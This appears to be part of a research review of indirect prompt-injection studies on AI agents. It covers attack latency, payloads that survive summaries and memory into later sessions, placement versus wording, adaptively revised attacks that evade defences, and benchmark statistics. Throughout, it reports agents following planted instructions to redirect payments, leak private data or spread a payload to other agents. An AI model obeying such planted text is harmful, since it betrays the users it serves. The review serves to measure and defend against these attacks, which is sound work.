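Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, a method for training agents to resist injections, call this delay attack latency:

Λ = *t*_dev − *t*_inj

Latency is *t*_dev − *t*_inj, where *t*_inj is the turn at which the payload appears and *t*_dev is the turn at which the agent first departs from the user's task to serve the attacker. If the Lisbon agent reads the hotel's page at turn 3 and first deviates in its message at turn 5, the latency is 2. The researchers also divide latency by the length of the run to compare short and long tasks.

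The delays in this work are a few turns long. To start their search, the researchers wrote attack patterns that aimed for delays of zero to three turns. The paper's worked example has a delay of two turns.

The injection turn is known exactly, but Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, estimates the deviation turn. It compares the attacked run with a run of the same task without a payload, and picks the first action that only the injection can explain. Agents don't always do a task the same way, so the model could mistake ordinary variation for the start of a hijack. It could also miss an early, subtle deviation. Either mistake could distort the measured delay substantially, since even a one-turn error is large when the delay is two or three turns.

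The researchers rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks to test whether delay makes them harder to stop. The new versions made the attacker's request part of a plausible workflow, with several ordinary tool calls before the harmful one. The attacker's goal, the payload's location and the targeted tool stayed the same. The table gives the attack success rates against the defences Meta-SecAlign, PIGuard (which screens incoming text) and TSGuard (which checks the agent's steps).

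| Defence | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |

The rewritten attacks clearly worked better, but the delay may not be the reason, because the rewriting also made the request look more like part of the job. In a second test, on attacks grouped by latency, PIGuard's failure rate rose from 26.3% to 42.1% as latency grew. Those groups contain different attacks, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 19 attacks per group, so the increase could amount to only three attacks.

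Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured a similar delay by putting a unique marker string in each payload and having a program, rather than a judge, search every tool call for it. When GPT-4o-mini obeyed, it usually did so one step after reading the payload, and never more than two. DeepSeek Chat mostly took two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the user's task first and carried out the attacker's instruction up to 12 steps after reading it. It isn't clear how many runs these figures cover, because the paper mentions 22 compromised runs in one place but its results add up to 49.

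All three studies show that an agent can continue its task before obeying a payload, so a normal next step is poor evidence that an attack has failed. They don't show that a payload remains dangerous after the agent rejects it, because latency is defined only for successful attacks and many of the attacks in *CODEL* were designed to take effect late. Jia and colleagues describe one run in which SmolLM3 wrote that the planted request was unrelated to its task and then sent money to the attacker's account in its next call, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

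### What a summary keeps

Text can't stay in an agent's context forever. Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one, and many agents save a summary of their work for later. The summary may omit the injected instruction, mention that a page contained it, or repeat it as a task. The closest evidence on which outcome is likely comes from experiments on stored memory.

Wang used the markers to follow a payload through two agents. The first read a web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and the second read the summary and sent a report. Both agents used the same model, and the first agent read the payload in every run.

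| Model | Runs | Marker reached the memory | Marker reached an outgoing call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

In 40 runs with the two Claude models, the payload never got past the summary. With the other three models, it got into the memory 19 times, and all 19 runs ended with the marker in an outgoing call. So whether the second agent was attacked depended on what the first agent wrote.

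All the runs used one kind of task, and Wang set the models to give nearly the same output each time, so 20 runs provide much less evidence than 20 different tasks would. The marker is also an imperfect stand-in for the instruction, since a summary could drop the marker and keep the request. Conversely, in a smaller test with PDF files, GPT-4o-mini copied the marker into memory in all six runs without a defence, but the marker reached an outgoing call in only one.

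In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of saving an agent's experience. They exposed web agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash to an attacker's pages, then gave them 20 unrelated tasks. When the memory kept the raw history, the attack succeeded in about 77% of the later rounds. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent instead saved its own reflections, and to between 3% and 15% when it distilled the history into reusable lessons.

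Summarising therefore removed most of the attack's effect, although nobody designed it as a defence. The researchers reasonably object that 15% is still far too high for an agent that can run commands on a computer. A summary that repeats the instruction as a general rule also extends it to tasks unrelated to the original page.

In the study's tests of memory without summaries, one type of agent kept only its most recent history. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer text filled the available space, but a payload designed to last stayed in the context throughout all the later rounds. It did so partly by getting the agent to return to the attacker's page, which put a fresh copy in the history each time. This repeated exposure is different from the lasting influence of a single reading, and it would presumably stop if someone took the page down.

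Another type of agent searched a database of 3,000 entries for relevant memories. The attack designed to last left about 240 copies in the database, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious. But the researchers had first given this agent 300 tasks that led it to the attacker's content, so the result doesn't describe an agent that comes across a single malicious page.

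### Later sessions

*MemHarmBench* measures the effect of timing more directly. Wang and colleagues planted a rule in one session and tested the agent in another. In the main study, agents that had saved an indirectly injected rule followed it in 59–76% of later sessions, depending on the agent program and the model. On average across the four combinations of program and model, agents in 56% of these sessions completed the work with the attacker's choice in it and showed no visible irregularity along the way.

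These rates are weak evidence of how often agents save a rule in practice. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and an agent that hadn't saved the rule got a second chance in the same session.

The test described earlier, with up to four unrelated sessions in between, used a single exposure. Among runs in which Claude Code had saved the rule at the start, the share that followed it changed as follows:

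| Model in Claude Code | No sessions in between | Four sessions in between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 50.0% |

If these rates kept falling by the same proportion per session, they would halve in about 18 sessions for GPT-5 and about 12 for Gemini. These figures only illustrate the speed, because the data don't show a smooth decline. For each model, nine cases changed from following the rule to not following it, and three changed the other way.

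A split of nine to three could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.15 on a sign test). Combining the two models gives 18 to 6, which is stronger evidence of a decline (p ≈ 0.02) if the two sets of results are independent. Some of the changes would probably have appeared with no gap, since Jia and colleagues found that two runs from the same starting point could disagree up to 35% of the time when agents reasoned before acting. The test also covers only one attack goal, promoting one option in a ranking, so a rule about payments might last for a longer or shorter time.

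*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) compared harm in the session where the agent reads the payload with harm in a later session. A user gave the agent a text, an image or a PDF and asked a question about it. The document also contained a rule for the agent to save in memory, which was to leak private information whenever it did a certain kind of office task, such as creating a calendar event. The last column of the table is a calculated estimate.

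| Agent and model | Rule saved | Leak in the same session | Leak in a later session | Saved and later leaked, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.7% | 37.5% | 92.5% | 64% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.4% | 52.2% | 82.5% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3-Max | 61.7% | 6.4% | 70.0% | 43% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | 65.8% | 75.8% | 57% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.5% | 73.9% | 60.0% | 47% |
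| OpenClaw, Qwen3-Max | 68.1% | 43.3% | 30.8% | 21% |

The later-session rates are sometimes higher than the share of documents whose rule the agent saved. That makes sense only if most of the later trials began with the rule already in memory. If they did, multiplying the two rates gives the share of documents that would lead to a later leak, which is fairer to compare with the same-session rate.

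On this estimate, all three models leaked more often in the later session when run in Claude Code, but more often in the first session when run in OpenClaw. This may be because the two programs save and load memory differently. The later-session rates also varied a lot between kinds of office task, so the exact figures deserve less weight than this pattern.

Claude Code with Qwen3-Max leaked in only 6.4% of first sessions, but it saved the attacker's rule in 61.7% of trials. A test that ended after the first session would have rated it fairly safe. This is the clearest evidence that a payload can stay dangerous when the agent doesn't follow it at once. However, the rule was conditional and the user's first request was only to answer a question, so the agent may have leaked rarely because the request didn't trigger the rule, rather than because it resisted the rule.

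### When the agent repeats the instruction itself

A planted instruction's influence could grow when an agent copies it into its own plan, summary or memory. A request on a hotel's page to send itineraries to an outside address is visibly part of a stranger's text, but in the agent's notes it may look like the user's preference, with nothing to show where it came from. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking largely from how text is written. If so, an agent could treat the instruction as more authoritative after putting it in its own words.

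In one banking run from the replay experiment, the agent's reasoning relabelled the planted instruction as a note from the user and wavered over whether to follow it. The researchers cut the reasoning off halfway and sampled four continuations. In all four, as in the original run, the agent redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker. The agent's earlier words clearly affected what it did next, but the planted instruction was still in the context too, so the test can't separate the two influences.

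Wang's results allow a more direct comparison, though he doesn't make it himself. In one scenario, he placed the payload in memory before the run began, and DeepSeek Chat obeyed it in 0 of 24 runs. In the two-agent scenario, DeepSeek read the payload from a summary that another copy of DeepSeek had written to memory, and obeyed it in 8 of 8 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a similar pattern. It obeyed in 0 of 20 runs when the payload was in memory from the start, and in 2 of 3 when GPT-4o-mini had copied the payload from a PDF.

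This result is consistent with compounding, but it has other possible explanations. The scenarios gave the agents different jobs and different text to read, and three runs are too few to establish anything about Haiku. The scoring also counted any outgoing call that contained the marker as a hijack. The second agent's job was to send a report on what it had read, so a report that merely quoted the summary would have counted.

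In *Zombie Agents*, the attack worked far less often after the agent had rewritten its history as a summary. Those success rates depend on both how often the instruction survives the rewriting and how often the agent obeys the surviving version. *Zombie Agents* doesn't report the second rate separately, so its results don't rule out that rewriting removes most instructions but makes the remaining ones more persuasive.

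Another test in *MemHarmBench* suggests that checks made when a rule is saved don't protect the agent afterwards. Wang and colleagues changed one field of the planted document so that the rule no longer seemed to apply to the record in question. Claude Code then saved the rule less often, by 20 percentage points with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it did save the rule, it still followed it in 62.5% of later sessions with GPT-5 and 66.7% with Gemini, despite the mismatch.

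The evidence so far supports the claims that agents copy planted instructions into their own text and that agents that later read the copy often obey it. It doesn't establish that the copy has more influence than the original would have had in the same place. An experimenter could test this by putting either the original payload or an agent's own note of it into the same memory entry, keeping the later task the same, and comparing how often the agent obeys. Repeating the test after the agent had rewritten its notes two or three more times would show whether the influence grows with each version or the instruction gradually drops out.

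## Placement compared with wording and choice of model

Suppose moving a payload from an email to a web page raises the ASR by ten percentage points. Whether that is a large effect depends on how much the rate would have changed with a reworded payload or a different model.

### Better placement, then better wording

Guo and colleagues measured the effects of placement and wording on GPT-4o. They started with a fixed template at the end of a randomly chosen source, then moved it to the end of the type of source that had worked best in earlier runs. Finally, they replaced the template with text from an attacker model they had trained. They used two sets of test cases, one with attacker goals new to the attacker model and one with new user tasks. The table gives conditional ASRs.

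| Wording and source | New attacker goals | New user tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Template, random source | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Template, best-ranked source | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Trained wording, best-ranked source | 62.7% | 81.8% |

With new attacker goals, better placement added 9 percentage points and better wording added 28. With new user tasks, placement added 38 points and wording only 5.

The difference may arise because Guo and colleagues ranked the sources by their average success in the training cases. That ranking probably still fitted the new user tasks, which came with familiar attacker goals, but it may have fitted new goals less well. Better wording also had less room to help once placement had raised the rate to 77%.

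The test sets are very small. Each case pairs one of ten user tasks with one of twelve attacker goals, so the 24 cases with new tasks cover only two tasks, and the 30 with new goals cover only three goals. Different tasks or goals could easily change which factor mattered more.

The table also doesn't include the trained wording in a random source. The closest result comes from letting the attacker model choose the source, which its main training hadn't rewarded. It then succeeded in 37.0% of cases with new goals and 75.7% with new tasks. Using the best-ranked source instead raised these rates by 26 and 6 points, respectively. Placement therefore helped more with new goals under the trained wording, but more with new tasks under the template. This suggests that the effect of placement depends on the wording, although the two comparisons don't match exactly because the model's own choices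 weren't random.

Training did not always improve the wording either. The researchers trained several versions of the attacker model, varying the weight given to an LLM's rating of the text. With the best-ranked source, one version succeeded in 30.3% of cases with new goals and another in 48.5% of cases with new tasks, both worse than the plain template in the same kind of source.

Choosing a good placement in advance was also hard. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rank the placements for each case and compared its rankings with the simple ranking from past results. With one attempt on the tool-use tasks, the simple ranking succeeded in 53% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 42%. GPT-5.4 did better on workflows for some numbers of attempts, and the two were about equal on coding. A developer who asks a model where an agent is weakest should therefore test the answer.

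Rashidi tested wording on GPT-4o-mini with the payload always in the first tool result. The ASR ranged from 25% for a plainly worded request to 75% for one that assigned the agent a new role. Rashidi reports that no pairwise difference was statistically significant, but compared each new wording only with the original, which succeeded in 60% of runs. Wording probably did matter, because Fisher's exact test on the two extremes (5 and 15 successes out of 20) gives a p-value of about 0.004, or about 0.02 after correcting for the six possible pairs.

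The 50-point range across wordings is slightly larger than the 40 points that Rashidi's original payload lost between depths 1 and 2. The payload lost those points mostly because the agent didn't read it, while the differences between wordings more likely reflect how often the agent obeyed a payload it had read.

### One payload on eight models

Guo and colleagues also tested one fixed payload on agents built on eight different models. The table gives conditional ASRs averaged over all sources in each testbed.

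| Model | Coding | Workflows | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

In coding, the choice of model changed the rate by up to 67 percentage points. Moving the payload between kinds of file changed GPT-5.4's rate by about 20 points, from 6% in code files to 26% in the README. Placement had a larger effect in the Slack tests by Sakib and colleagues, where moving a payload from tool results to tool descriptions lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 96% to 4%.

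In the coding and workflow columns, the Claude models ran in Anthropic's agent program and the others in OpenAI's, so some of the differences between models could come from the programs. All the agents used the same program for the tool-use tasks. A low rate in one testbed is also weak evidence about another, since GPT-5-mini obeyed about a fifth of the payloads it read in coding and workflows but none in tool use.

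The zeros create a floor effect, meaning that the rates are too low for a difference to show. Opus 5 obeyed no payloads in coding, so its measured rate is 0% for every kind of file, but placement could still affect it. If its true rates were 0.2% for the README and 0.02% for code files, placement would have a tenfold effect, but an experiment with 300 payloads read in each kind of file would record no hijacks about half the time.

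Attacks can succeed too rarely to show whether placement matters, and this depends on the wording as well as the model. A placement study on GPT-5.4 that used only Guo and colleagues' three fixed templates would have recorded a success rate of zero in every placement and shown nothing about the effect of placement. Their trained attacker's text succeeded a third of the time in the same placements.

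Wording that improves an attack on one model may not work on another. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared two automated methods for improving attacks, using 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, one method succeeded in 45.2% of cases and the other in 24.1%. Attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.

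### Fixed and adapted injections on web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed injections with ones that an attacker could revise. Most of the injections in its benchmark came from live websites that a working browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each injection's wording but rewrote the page around it to protect privacy.

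The researchers tested agents built on seven models with 1,024 tasks. Each test began with the original injection. If it failed, other models used the agent's response to revise it, for up to 64 attempts in all. The last column of the table shows the estimated success rate if the original injection were tried 64 times independently.

| Model | Original injection | With revisions | 64 independent tries, calculated |
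|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

The large increases come partly from the number of attempts, since an attacker with 64 tries has more chances to succeed than one with a single try, even if the text never changes. The last column probably overstates this advantage, because repeated tries of one text are rarely independent. The rates for GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 are still well above that estimate, so revising the text must have helped against them. For the two Gemini models and DeepSeek, the rates are too close to the estimate to separate the effect of revision from that of repetition. Repeating the original injection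 64 times on the same tasks would allow a direct comparison.

The revisions could also change the formatting and placement of the injection. Some of the gain may therefore be a placement effect.

The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. With revisions, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57% of cases when the attacker wanted to change only the agent's answer, and in 7.90% when the attack had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. The lower figures are closer to the hijack rate as judged by the agent's actions.

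These results limit what a placement study with one fixed payload can establish. Suppose an injection succeeds 2% of the time on a hotel's web page and 1% of the time in an email. After an attacker revises the payload for each source, the rates might be 90% and 88%, or 90% and 30%. In the first case, guarding only the web page would give little protection, because an attacker could switch to email and do almost as well. The original rates don't show which case applies.

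Placements can also rank differently depending on the attack, as they did between Lee and colleagues' own attack, which revised its text for each case, and the five others they ran. A test with a fixed payload can still measure the risk from an attacker who copies a known text without revising it. To measure the risk from a more persistent attacker, a test must allow the same number of revisions in every placement.

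### What system cards and competitions measure

AI developers report injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they evaluated a model. Several recent results use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public attack competitions. Competitors can revise an attack after it fails, but the benchmark built from these competitions replays a fixed selection of attacks.

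OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, computer use and tool use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures combine the three settings, so readers can't tell from them whether an agent is easier to hijack in one setting than another.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results Anthropic published for its own and other companies' models, again with 15 attempts. The rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate is 7 points lower in Anthropic's results than in OpenAI's, and the two companies may have used different attacks, model settings or safeguards. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't safely be compared with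 Opus 5's 2.0%, though comparing two models within one set of results is more reasonable.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has newer results for a wider range of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the chance of a successful injection across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, but the later Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the tracker. Although the tests differ, this contrast is a good reason not to assume that a placement ranking for one model applies to its successor.

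Other tests let the attacker adapt, including Anthropic's separate tests of coding, computer use and browser use. Anthropic has also run a live bug bounty. Results can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

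That gap is larger than most of the placement effects described earlier, but it doesn't measure the effect of channel alone. A coding agent mostly reads text and runs commands, while an agent with a graphical interface looks at screenshots and clicks. The user's tasks and the attacker's possible goals also differ.

Anthropic reports that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most at resisting injections in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is an independent trial, a true success rate of up to 2.9% is still compatible with that result (the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but also that the newer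 model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

As models improve, these tests run into the floor effect. OpenAI stopped reporting two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. In its internal tests with an automated attacker, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Identifying the most dangerous placement would require splitting the 0.21% that succeeded by placement.

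The published rates also measure different things. In a browser test of its 2025 models, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and counted only attacks that the model encountered, which makes the result a conditional ASR. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without added safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The Gray Swan results give the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Two published figures can therefore differ because of the attacker, the number of attempts, the safeguards or the counting method, as well as the model or the setting.

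### A test that could separate the effects

A sound test of placement would cover every combination of injection step, position, channel and task length. For the Lisbon trip, four steps, three positions, four channels and two task lengths make 96 combinations, or 480 if each is tested with five wordings. As in the earlier versions of the trip, the experimenter would vary the reading order and put any extra errands after the message.

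Crossing the variables in this way makes efficient use of the runs, because each run counts towards all four comparisons. If an experimenter spreads 1,000 runs evenly over the combinations, each step gets 250 runs, each channel gets 250, each position gets about 333 and each task length gets 500. The experimenter would also search each agent's context to confirm that the payload reached it, and run the same tasks without a payload.

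The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. To compare two conditional rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of payloads that the agent must read in each placement is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose the experimenter expects the agent to obey 20% of the payloads it reads at step 1 and 10% of those it reads at step 4. Then

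*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196

If the agent reads the payload in 80% of runs, the experimenter needs 245 runs at each step, or 980 for all four steps, so the 1,000 runs would be just enough. Comparing the 12 individual combinations of step and position would take 245 runs for each, or 2,940 in total.

The floor effect makes the same doubling much harder to detect when the rates are low:

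| Rates to compare | Payloads read in each placement |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A researcher who wants to study placement on a very resistant model therefore needs either an enormous number of runs or a stronger attack.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating one scenario is useful because an agent can behave differently each time, but the repeats provide less information than new scenarios. If *V* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios, then *m* repeats of one scenario are worth about

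*m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*V*]

independent runs. At the values that Jia and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, 0.62 with written reasoning and 0.91 without it, five repeats are worth about 1.4 and 1.1 independent runs respectively. Repeats of a whole task would probably vary somewhat more than their replays did.

With a *V* of 0.62 and five repeats per scenario, the experimenter would need about 680 read payloads in each placement, spread over about 136 scenarios, instead of 196. Running more scenarios fewer times each would reduce the number needed. Using the same scenarios in every placement would also help, because scenarios that are easy or hard to attack everywhere would then affect both rates alike.

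The experimenter should also use the same wordings in every placement and report the results for each wording separately. If step 1 has the highest rate under all five wordings, the result is more likely to hold for a sixth than if it depends on one of them. A second part could let an attacker revise the payload, with the same limit on attempts in each placement. With 200 scenarios at each of four steps and up to 64 attempts per scenario, this could take up to 51,200 runs.
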